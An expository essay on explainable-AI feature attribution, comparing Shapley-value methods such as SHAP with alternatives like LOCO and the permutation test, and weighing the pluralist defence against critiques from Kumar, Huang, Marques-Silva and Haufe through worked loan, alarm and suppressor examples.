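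| This borrower defaulted. Which entries led the model astray? | Conditional | Loss on one prediction | Shapley value | LossSHAP |
| How much does the current model's accuracy depend on this column? | Marginal | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature | Permutation test |
| Could we stop collecting this column and train a new model without it? | Separately trained model | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature | LOCO |
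| Which three entries come closest to reproducing the model's output for this applicant? | Surrogate model | Loss against the model's own output | Best set of a given size | L2X |

The permutation test and LOCO show why the wording matters. Suppose the form asks for both monthly and annual income, and the current model reads only the annual figure. The permutation test gives the annual column a high score, while LOCO gives it a score near zero because a retrained model can use the monthly figure instead. Both results are useful to the bank, which has to keep collecting annual income while it runs the current model but can stop asking for it when it next retrains.

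Two methods can also share a formula and have little else in common. Statisticians use Shapley values to divide a regression's R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression explains. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) notes that this method and SHAP both involve prediction models and Shapley values but "otherwise have little relation". Knowing that a score is a Shapley value is therefore not enough to know what it measures.

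Even a full row of the table can leave the question underspecified, because the result also depends on the comparison group. For the earlier applicant with sufficient income, collateral and a guarantor, a baseline of zeros means a comparison with someone who has none of these. The Shapley values are then 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for collateral and guarantor. If the applicant is instead compared with people who had sufficient income but were refused because they had neither collateral nor a guarantor, the baseline includes sufficient income. Removing income then changes nothing, so income scores 0. Either form of security is enough for approval, so collateral and guarantor score 1/2 each.

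The first set of scores explains why the bank approved this applicant but would refuse someone with nothing to offer. The second explains why it approved this applicant but refused others with enough income. Chen and colleagues give a medical example, in which comparing an older man with other older men explains why his predicted risk of death differs from theirs. They recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley scores report the removal rule, the comparison data and the estimation method. On the pluralist view, these details are essential because without them a reader cannot tell which question the scores answer.

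### Why ask about removal at all?

A precise definition does not guarantee that a quantity is worth knowing. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which conditional removal averages the model's predictions over the training examples that exactly match the features present. With finely measured data, every value may occur only once. In that case, as soon as one feature is present, the only match is the example being explained. The first feature added gets the whole difference between this prediction and the average one, and later features get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model computes.

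These scores fully satisfy the first premise, but they don't show how the features differ. The defence therefore needs a reason to think that the questions are legitimate, and Covert and colleagues offer two kinds of support that can be used here.

A person who asks for an explanation of a prediction wants to know what caused the model to make it. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill described five methods for finding causes. One of them, the method of difference, compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the outcome occurs in only one case, that difference is the cause, or part of it. Psychologists call the corresponding habit of thought a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines one event away and asks whether the outcome would still have happened.

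Removing a feature from a model follows the same logic. If the model approves a full loan application but refuses the same application without income, then income is a cause of the approval. This comparison identifies causes of the model's output, but data of this kind cannot easily show whether income causes people to repay their loans.

Mill's method supports the marginal contribution, which compares two coalitions that differ in one feature. It gives no rule for combining many such comparisons, so the weights in a Shapley value need a separate justification. A pluralist can accept this, since Mill's method supports single-feature removal, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value equally.

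The removal rule also has a parallel in psychology. According to norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986, people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with alternatives they remember or imagine, holding some features of the situation fixed and varying others. Removal rules that average over possible values similarly hold the present features fixed and vary the absent ones. Merrick and Taly had earlier made a similar observation to justify the way SHAP removes features.

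Norm theory doesn't settle which alternatives should count, because it describes how people think, and people with different experience can have different ideas of what is normal. Covert and colleagues look for guidance in a 1982 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked how people mentally undo an unwelcome event. People tended to change whatever was surprising about the story. If a driver crashes on an unusual route home, they imagine the driver taking the usual one. Covert and colleagues see a resemblance to conditional removal, which gives more weight to values that are plausible given the rest of the input.

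The resemblance is loose. People in such studies choose one change that would have prevented the event, whereas conditional removal averages over every plausible value, including those that leave the outcome unchanged. The findings also concern how people assign blame, which they may do badly. Covert and colleagues describe their review of the psychology as far from comprehensive. The psychology makes removal a natural thing to ask about, but it is much less help in choosing between removal rules.

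### Scores as amounts of information

The other support comes from information theory, and it is more exact but needs two assumptions. The method must use conditional removal, and the model must be optimal, which for a classifier means that its outputs are the true probabilities of each label given the features. Under these assumptions, the prediction for a coalition S is the true probability of each label given only the features in S:

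$$F(x_S) = p(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$$

Suppose the loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label y. The value function for the loss on one prediction is then

$$u(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)} + \log p(y)$$

The fraction compares the probability of the correct label with and without knowledge of the features in S. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the features and the label, and it measures how much less surprising the label is to someone who knows the features. The last term is the same for every coalition, so it has no effect on any marginal contribution. Averaging over the whole dataset gives

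$$u(S) = I(Y; X_S) - H(Y)$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has seen the features. The first term, I(Y; X_S), is the mutual information between the features and the label, the average amount that the features reveal about it.

For example, suppose half of all applicants have sufficient income. Three quarters of them repay their loans, as do one quarter of the others, so half of all applicants repay. If an applicant with sufficient income repays, knowing the income raises the probability of the correct label from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 0.58 bits. If the applicant defaults, it lowers that probability from 1/2 to 1/4, a loss of 1 bit. Knowing income raises the probability of the correct label for three quarters of all applicants and lowers it for the rest, so the average gain is 0.19 bits, which is the mutual information between income and repayment. With more features,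 SAGE uses Shapley values to divide the total mutual information among them.

Covert and colleagues derive a similar meaning for each of the other value functions:

| Model behaviour | What u(S) measures, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| One prediction | Probability of the chosen label, given the features in S |
| Loss on one prediction | Pointwise mutual information between those features and the actual label |
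| Loss over a dataset | Mutual information between those features and the label |
| Loss over a dataset, against the model's own output | Mutual information between those features and the model's output |

These are recognised quantities with uses outside machine learning, which is a better argument for their legitimacy than the analogy with human reasoning. But the first three rows assume an optimal model, and their right-hand sides refer only to the data. Two optimal models that get the same information from different columns would therefore receive the same scores. A scientist can learn from these scores about the relationship between the features and the outcome, but a developer learns little about how the model works. The last row requires conditional removal but no optimal model, and it does describe the model's output.

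The assumption about removal also limits the support to some of the methods in the bank's table. KernelSHAP and the permutation test use marginal removal, so they qualify only if the features are statistically independent. Covert and colleagues' framework includes every removal rule, but they prove that conditional removal is the only one consistent with both the laws of probability and the actual distribution of the data, and they present this as a reason to prefer it. They accept that other rules may be preferable for a user who wants to know how the model calculates its predictions.

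### Is the Shapley value the most complete answer?

A similar question arises about the summary rule. If different summary rules answer different questions, in what sense can one be more complete than the rest? Covert and colleagues write that no single value function provides the "right" approach to explaining a model, but that the Shapley value provides, in their view, "the most complete summary of how a model works". These claims are consistent, because the first is about the first two choices and only the second is about the third, the summary rule. But the second premise of the pluralist defence covers all three choices, so it applies to the summary rule too.

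Covert and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring Shapley values to Banzhaf values. The first is efficiency, which Banzhaf values lack. This is a good reason when the question is how to divide a total. Someone who asks whether the approval would still be granted without the guarantor has no total to divide, so efficiency is irrelevant to the answer.

The second reason is that Shapley values reflect interactions that single removals miss, such as the one between collateral and guarantor in the loan example, where single removals give both a score of 0. Single removals can also give a score of 0 to every feature in a correlated group that matters a great deal as a whole. This counts against using single removals as an all-purpose summary, but the Banzhaf value also gives collateral and guarantor some credit, so both reasons are needed to single out Shapley.

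No list of three scores can be literally complete, because the value function for three features has eight values. A second loan model could award points, 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for collateral and a guarantor. With zeros as the baseline, its Shapley values for this applicant would be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the original model's. But without income, the original model's output falls from 1 to 0, while the points model's output would fall only to 1/3. Removing one feature at a time gives a much cruder summary, but it reveals this difference, which the Shapley values miss, with scores of 1, 0 and 0 for the original model and 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the points model.

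The claim is more defensible as advice about a default. A Shapley value draws on every coalition, so it is a reasonable choice for someone with a broad interest in the model and no narrower question. Some of Covert and colleagues' experiments support this reading. In one, they explained a model's loss on 100 images of handwritten digits and then tested the explanations by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking should make the loss rise quickly, which gives a high score. They ran the test with different ways of deleting pixels:

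| Explanation | Score when the test sets deleted pixels to zero | Score when the test uses a surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, removal by zeros | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, removal by surrogate | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Each explanation scores best when the test removes pixels the same way the explanation did. A pluralist would expect this, and it means that the test cannot compare removal rules neutrally. Within each version of the test, however, explanations that used Shapley values got the highest scores. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the test itself. It deletes pixels step by step and so covers coalitions of every size, and the Shapley formula gives every size equal weight. So the success of Shapley values is also partly a result of how the test is designed.

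A separate experiment on breast cancer data is less open to this objection. The task was to find genes that distinguish types of tumour. Covert and colleagues judged each explanation by training new models on its top-ranked genes, using between one and twenty of them. Shapley values combined with a surrogate gave the best results overall, although the Shapley formula was not designed for choosing small sets of features. The mean when included, which is the formula RISE uses, did about as well.

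Even in a default method, completeness can make explanations harder to understand. Covert and colleagues cite a study in which people shown SHAP charts were less likely to understand them, and found them more mentally demanding, than people shown simpler explanations. They suggest that a short list of the features that dominated a prediction may serve a non-technical user better, even though it omits most of the information in the Shapley values.

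## The Objection That Shapley Values Answer the Wrong Question

Even if attribution methods answer different questions, a critic can argue that hardly anyone asks the question Shapley values answer. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue roughly this in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They say the case for Shapley explanations rests on the formula's mathematical properties and on its fit with people's reasons for wanting explanations, and they criticize both. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva instead construct small logical functions in which the highest score goes to a feature that plays no part in determining the prediction.

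### Rules made for sharing a payoff

Shapley's axioms suit a company sharing out its profit, because the whole profit has to go to someone and two employees who contribute the same have an equal claim to it. Features have no such claims, so an explanation can leave part of a prediction unassigned, or credit the same amount to two features, without being unfair to them.

Kumar and colleagues focus on additivity, the axiom about sums of value functions. They cite Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the dummy property, in their game theory textbook. Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving 0 to every feature that never matters and splitting the total equally among the rest.

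That rule is useless for a linear model. Suppose two independent features move a prediction away from its average by 9 and 1. Their Shapley values are 9 and 1, while the equal split gives them 5 each. Kumar and colleagues accept that the Shapley value matches intuition here. They then argue that it is just as uninformative for models that are not additive, and give the example of a model that multiplies its inputs:

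$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$$

Suppose a model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is absent, the average output is 0, so every coalition except the full one has a value of 0. Each feature then gets the same Shapley score, f(x)/d, regardless of its own value. With two features equal to 1 and 10, the output is 10 and both score 5.

The example is sound, but it does not show that additivity is the problem. The two features make identical contributions to every coalition, so symmetry alone gives them equal scores, and efficiency fixes those scores at 5. The Banzhaf value and removing one feature at a time also give the two features equal scores. The equality comes from the value function and does not depend on any axiom about adding games.

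A pluralist would say that equal scores are right for the question asked, because losing either feature takes the expected output from 10 to 0. But Kumar and colleagues want to know which change in the data would move the prediction most, and the scores don't show that. Raising the first feature from 1 to 2 adds 10 to the output, while raising the second from 10 to 11 adds only 1. The pluralist's reply works here, but it gives up the appeal to the axioms that advocates of SHAP often rely on, since the axioms give no reason to think the user needs a total divided among the features.

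Symmetry causes a different problem, which the reply handles less well. Suppose a model approves applicants who have both sufficient income and collateral. Half of all applicants have sufficient income and half have collateral, independently of each other. For an applicant with both, income and collateral score 3/8 each. Now suppose the form records collateral in two columns that always agree. Under conditional removal, either column reveals the other, so symmetry gives them the same score. Income rises to 5/12 and each collateral column gets 1/6, so the total for collateral falls from 3/8 to 1/3, even though the model's decisions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different figures, depending on which columns the auditors count as features.

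The three choices that define a removal-based method do not include the list of features, so the framework gives no basis for choosing between the two lists, even if each could be said to correspond to a different question. In 2019, Frye and colleagues proposed a remedy that gives up symmetry and considers only some orders of arrival, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If the second column is a copy of the first and the method always adds the copy last, the copy scores 0 and the other scores return to 3/8. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends on how much the analyst knows about causes.

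### What people want from an explanation

For the human side of their argument, Kumar and colleagues use Selbst and Barocas's list of three purposes of explanation. An explanation can show respect for the person affected by a decision, help that person get a different result, or let others judge whether the model's rules are acceptable.

For the first purpose, Kumar and colleagues turn to research on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller's survey of that research found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may be an outcome nobody could receive. If a model approves 60% of applicants, the average is 0.6, but every applicant gets either a 0 or a 1. The pluralist can give a good answer by replacing the average with an applicant or group the person has in mind. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this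 option but warn that it can require running the model on unrealistic inputs.

They also doubt that averaging many contrasts makes sense, because people prefer some contrasts to others. Their example, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is a species of beetle that grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. This has the same structure as the loan model, with temperature in place of income and the mutations in place of collateral and guarantor. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Lipton argues that people would name the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is.

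Removing one feature at a time gives 1 for temperature and 0 for each mutation, so a pluralist can recommend that summary rule. However, Lipton thinks that people prefer the temperature as an explanation even when they know which mutation was responsible, and the rule doesn't always favour the temperature. If a beetle has only the first mutation, removing that mutation also prevents long wings, so the mutation and the temperature both score 1. They still differ because every long-winged beetle was exposed to the temperature, whereas some have only the other mutation. A method could capture this difference by averaging the effect of single removals over all long-winged beetles. The framework can therefore express Lipton's question, but only with a summary rule and a model behaviour that both differ from SHAP's.

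The second purpose, helping people change their result, gives Kumar and colleagues their simplest example. A model has one input, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. A person who sees this large positive score, and knows that 1 is above average, may try to raise x further. But the output is already at its maximum, and any change to x will lower it. The pluralist agrees that the score is the wrong tool here and recommends methods that search for changes that would improve the outcome. Some of these methods consider only features that a person can change.

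The reply is weakest for the third purpose, which Kumar and colleagues say is the most common in practice. They list four things a data scientist might want to know: whether someone made an error in preparing a feature's data, whether the model relies on accidental patterns in its training data, whether it has inappropriate biases, and whether its accuracy would improve with a feature added or left out. LOCO, which retrains the model without a feature, addresses the last question. No combination of removal rule, behaviour and summary rule directly answers the first three, because the answers depend on facts about the data or on judgements about what is appropriate. Kumar and colleagues grant that Shapley values might help an investigation that leads to such answers.

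People may also mistake the scores for answers. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. At a company that Passi and Jackson observed, managers judged a model useful because its most heavily weighted features matched their intuitions about the business.

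Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley explanations "except in narrowly constrained settings where they admit a clear interpretation", but they do not list these settings. They work through only one case in which the scores behave intuitively, a linear model with independent features. This is a small concession, because removing one feature at a time gives the same scores there with far less computation.

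Kumar and colleagues conclude by calling for methods designed around specific uses, which is close to what a pluralist would recommend. The remaining disagreement is about which method should be the default. Covert and colleagues offer the Shapley value as the most complete summary for someone with a general interest in a model. Kumar and colleagues reply, in effect, that people have particular purposes, and that a score that serves none of these purposes directly is a poor default. The pluralist defence shows that the score is not an error, but it does not answer this objection.

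### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, first checked the SHAP software against exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They then compared the exact values with explanations from formal logic and found a problem with the values themselves.

Their standard is relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the loan example, the minimal sufficient sets are income with collateral and income with guarantor, so all three features are relevant. Favourite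 colour, which the model ignores, is irrelevant.

A feature can also be irrelevant to one prediction even though the model uses it for others. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of four inputs that we can picture as an alarm with three sensors and a switch. The alarm sounds (the function outputs 1) if the switch is on and exactly one sensor reads 0.

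| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Output with switch off | Output with switch on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three sensors currently read 1, the switch is on, and the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence whatever the position of the switch. If any of those readings is unknown, silence is not guaranteed, even if we know the switch is on, because the unknown sensor might read 0. The three sensors therefore form the only minimal sufficient set, and the switch is irrelevant.

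To compute Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat the four inputs as independent and each absent input as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Marginal and conditional removal then give the same result, so the choice between them has no bearing on this example. The value of a coalition is the probability that the alarm sounds given the inputs in it:

| Sensors known to read 1 | Switch unknown | Switch known to be on |
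|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

The switch adds 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 or 0 when zero, one, two or three sensors are already known, respectively. The Shapley value weights these four cases equally, so the switch scores 11/64, or about 0.17. A sensor's average contribution is 1/16 when it joins an empty coalition, 1/24 when it joins one other input, −1/12 when it joins two and −1/2 when it joins three, so each sensor scores −23/192, or about −0.12. The irrelevant switch has the largest score of the four inputs in absolute value.

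Pluralists reply that relevance and average effect are different questions. Someone who knows nothing about the sensors and learns that the switch is on should raise their estimate of the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value reflects this effect, while relevance does not. The signs also make sense, since the switch makes an alarm more likely and the sensors make the silence that occurred more likely. The example does not violate the dummy property, because the switch changes the value of most coalitions.

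As a defence of the arithmetic, this succeeds. The framework even contains a rule that gives every irrelevant feature a score of 0, which is to remove one feature at a time from the full set. Without the switch, the three sensors still guarantee silence. (The converse fails, because collateral is relevant in the loan example and also scores 0 under that rule.)

The critics respond by pointing to what people have been told about Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva write that the values are widely taken to measure a feature's actual influence, and cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promise a score of 0 to any feature that does not influence the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko mean a feature that never changes any coalition's value, but a reader who wants to know why the alarm is silent could easily take them to mean a feature that made no difference to the silence. The switch has no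 influence in that second sense, yet it gets the highest score.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, also reject the appeal to signs, since the switch is needed neither to keep the alarm silent nor to change that outcome. To find out how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs, with sixteen predictions each. They report the share of functions with at least one affected prediction. Their counts also give the share of predictions affected, which is much lower for the more serious problems:

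| Problem | Functions affected | Predictions affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The third row is a case that signs cannot explain. But these cases come from a list of all possible functions, not from a sample of trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with these problems also exist for every larger number of features, but they do not prove what share of functions or predictions is affected.

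A later example is harder for the defence, because a feature that settles the prediction scores exactly 0. It comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. The model has two binary inputs, and α can be any number except 0:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and $x_1$ alone guarantees it. But the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0, while that of $x_2$ is α, which can be as large as one likes. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by α, and learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output by α, so the two effects cancel. The score of 0 is a correct average of two large effects, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that $x_1$ does not matter.

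Relevance is still not the right measure of importance for every purpose. It treats all possible inputs alike, so a feature can be relevant because of one combination of values that never occurs in practice. It also doesn't come in degrees, so a feature is either relevant or not. These are advantages for a safety engineer who needs a guarantee, but someone who wants to know what usually drives a model's output would prefer an average. Both questions are legitimate, as the pluralist holds, but the critics are right that readers can't tell which one a score answers when it is called "importance."

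### The critics keep the Shapley average

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, put the blame on the value function alone. They kept Shapley's formula and replaced the average output with a test of sufficiency:

$$u(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

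For the alarm, a coalition is now worth 1 only if it contains all three sensors. In each ordering, the last sensor to join gets the credit, so averaged over all orderings each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0. In the two-input example, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this value function a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

The critics also tried a milder change, which measures the probability that the prediction stays the same. It helps when a model has several classes with arbitrary numbers as labels, because averaging those numbers makes the scores depend on the labelling. They tested it on six decision trees from their own earlier work, with 112 inputs in total. The standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. With only two classes, however, the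 change only reverses the signs of some scores, so the alarm's switch would still rank first.

The argument for the sufficiency test comes from voting. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik used the Shapley value to measure the power of voters, crediting a voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Marques-Silva and colleagues likewise credit a feature that makes an insufficient set sufficient when added. They present this as a reason to keep Shapley values in explanation, although they still reject the current versions of SHAP.

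Checking sufficiency takes a lot of computation. For some logical circuits, fast algorithms can compute the usual Shapley scores exactly, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. Marques-Silva and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, therefore checks only a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches it has the same prediction, so a small sample can make an insufficient set look sufficient.

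Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. When SHAP's scores were ranked by absolute value, the average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.31 on data about adults' incomes and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. The two programs measure different things, so low overlap shows only that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice. Marques-Silva and colleagues take it as evidence that SHAP misleads people, but that conclusion assumes that sufficiency was the right thing to measure.

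The critics have since revised their own value function. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) object that the sufficiency test is too coarse because it gives 0 to every insufficient set, even one that nearly guarantees the prediction. In their example, a model has three features and any two of them guarantee the prediction, so each feature scores 1/3 under the sufficiency test. No change to a single feature alters the prediction, but seven changes to two features do. The new value function counts how many of these seven changes a coalition rules out when its features are held fixed. The first feature alone rules out five, the second three and the third six. Before a constant rescaling, the Shapley value divides the seven among the features as 2.5, 1.5 and 3. The Banzhaf value, which they offer as an alternative,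 gives the same division.

Although the critics set out to refute Shapley values, their repairs fit the three-choice framework well, because they change the parts that Covert and colleagues had identified. For the alarm, the sufficiency test amounts to a new removal rule that uses the highest output the absent features could produce instead of the average output over them. The 2025 paper also varies the summary rule, and notes that different choices "can lead to different outcomes".

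The work of Létoffé and colleagues supports the framework as a description of how methods differ, but not the pluralist claim that each method answers a legitimate question. They list properties that any value function used for explanation should have, including that irrelevant features, and only those, receive a score of 0. SHAP's usual value function lacks this property, so they consider it misleading whatever question it answers. A pluralist would require the property for one purpose, such as certifying that a prediction cannot change, but would want a separate argument for requiring it for all the others.

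## The View That the Defence Shifts the Burden to Users

According to the pluralist defence, critics should judge each method by its own question. Critics who take this third position object that the defence leaves users to connect that question to their own. Users ask questions in ordinary words, such as whether a hiring model treats women unfairly, and someone has to turn these into formal questions and show that a method's scores answer them. Until someone has done this work, these critics say, a method can be useless even if it answers a precise question. They can make this objection without claiming that Shapley values are wrong or that some other score is better.

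### A method that defines its own problem

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers often design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. Few state what a user may conclude from the scores, or under which assumptions. The reasoning becomes circular, because "the method defines the problem it solves". Their example is LIME, whose inventors never specified which features a correct explanation should highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as correct.

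This charge bears on the first premise of the pluralist defence, that every score is a precisely defined quantity once someone has fixed the three choices. Any formula can meet that standard. If we multiplied each feature's Shapley value by the number of letters in the feature's name, the result would be precisely defined, but nobody would need it. The ordinary Shapley value has a similar problem, because hardly anyone at a bank wonders how much income adds on average when the parts of an application arrive in random order. That question comes from the formula, so it can't be used to justify the formula. A pluralist has to show that someone needs the quantity for a reason that doesn't mention the method. This is easy for LOCO, because a bank may want to stop collecting a column whether or not it has heard of LOCO.

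Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation. They describe a regulator who checks whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician who worries that a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to drop inputs that the model doesn't use. No single explanation could serve all three. A pluralist would agree with this, but would disagree about the order of work. Haufe and colleagues would find out what people need to know and write it down as a formal problem before designing a method, proving what it does, and testing it on data where the right answer is known in advance. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) also criticises the field for having lacked a formal problem definition, but it proposes one for feature attribution as a whole.

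One of their examples of good practice is algorithmic recourse, the search for changes that would get a person a better outcome. Karimi and colleagues defined the task as finding the smallest interventions that would change the prediction, given a model of which variables cause which. This definition let them show that the task generally requires perfect knowledge of those causal relations, which observational data cannot provide. They then developed methods that work with incomplete causal knowledge.

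A formal definition can still be the wrong one. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can readily prove that a formalization matches what people meant, and they recommend seeking consensus among people from different disciplines and professions. Their process therefore also depends on judgement, but researchers and users would exercise it together before building the method, instead of leaving it to whoever reads the chart.

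### Many methods and few definitions

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) urge explainability researchers to put foundations before new methods. *Position*, their paper, offers some evidence that the field works in the wrong order. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% claimed to define formally what explainability or interpretability means. The 11% figure is rough because the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked, and an error rate of 12% is large next to a share of 11%.

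They also surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Nine of the 43 respondents had used only models simple enough to understand directly, so the main analysis covers the other 34, of whom 24 worked in academia. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 71% |
| Wanted to understand patterns in a dataset | 59% |
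| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 53% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of the explanation | 44% |
| Found it unclear how to set the method's parameters | 26% |
| Did not know which method to choose | 24% |
| Said the method helped significantly or moderately | 76% |

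The 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 different methods. A pluralist would not object to this variety if the users had matched their methods to their questions, but the most common reasons for choosing a method were convenience and popularity. The table's figures imply that at least seven people said both that the method had helped them and that they didn't know how to check it.

This is a small, mostly academic sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. That would inflate the share who said the method had helped, but it doesn't obviously explain why so many reported trouble checking it.

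Moshkovitz and colleagues also object to parameters with no stated meaning, such as the LIME parameter that determines which altered inputs count as near the original. The framework helps here because a user who sets LIME's weights to yield Shapley or Banzhaf values at least knows what the scores measure.

An explanation method can have an explicit objective that is still wrong for the user's purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, as a model of clarity. Yet Haufe and colleagues list counterfactuals among the methods that can direct attention to features with no connection to the real outcome.

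### Credit for a feature unrelated to the outcome

Haufe and colleagues' own formal requirement is the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target, the real outcome that the model learned to predict. A feature is associated with the target if knowing its value alone changes the probabilities of the outcome. They consider the property necessary but not sufficient for diagnosing models and data, making scientific discoveries, and finding things worth changing in the world.

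SHAP, LIME, the permutation test and Integrated Gradients all lack the property, because they can credit a suppressor. A suppressor carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it helps a model remove noise from another feature. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can improve its predictions by adjusting each reading for the patient's age.

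The following illustration simplifies an example that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Let Z be the outcome and N some noise. They are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The model receives two features and subtracts one from the other:

$$X_1 = Z + N, \qquad X_2 = N, \qquad f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 - X_2 = Z$$

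The model is always right, although $X_2$ is pure noise and independent of Z.

When Z and N are both 1, $X_1$ is 2 and $X_2$ is 1. Under marginal removal, the average output is 0 with both features absent, 2 with only $X_1$ present and −1 with only $X_2$ present. The full prediction is 1. Adding $X_2$ lowers the value by 1 whether it comes first or second, so it scores −1. Under conditional removal, $X_2$ scores 0 because Z must be 1 when $X_1 = 2$, and $X_2$ alone gives no information about Z.

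Now let Z be 1 and N be −1, so the features are 0 and −1. When $X_1$ is 0, Z is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Neither feature alone gives any information about Z, but together they determine it. Conditional removal therefore splits the credit equally, giving the noise 1/2.

| Case | Features | Marginal removal: $X_1$, $X_2$ | Conditional removal: $X_1$, $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, N = 1 | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
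| Z = 1, N = −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the second case, marginal removal even gives all the credit to the noise and none to the only feature associated with the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues note that the result for Shapley values may depend on the value function. In this illustration, using mutual information as the value function to explain a whole dataset doesn't solve the problem. On average, $X_1$ alone provides half a bit of information about $Z$, $X_2$ alone provides none, and the two together provide one bit. The Shapley value of $X_2$ is still a quarter of a bit.

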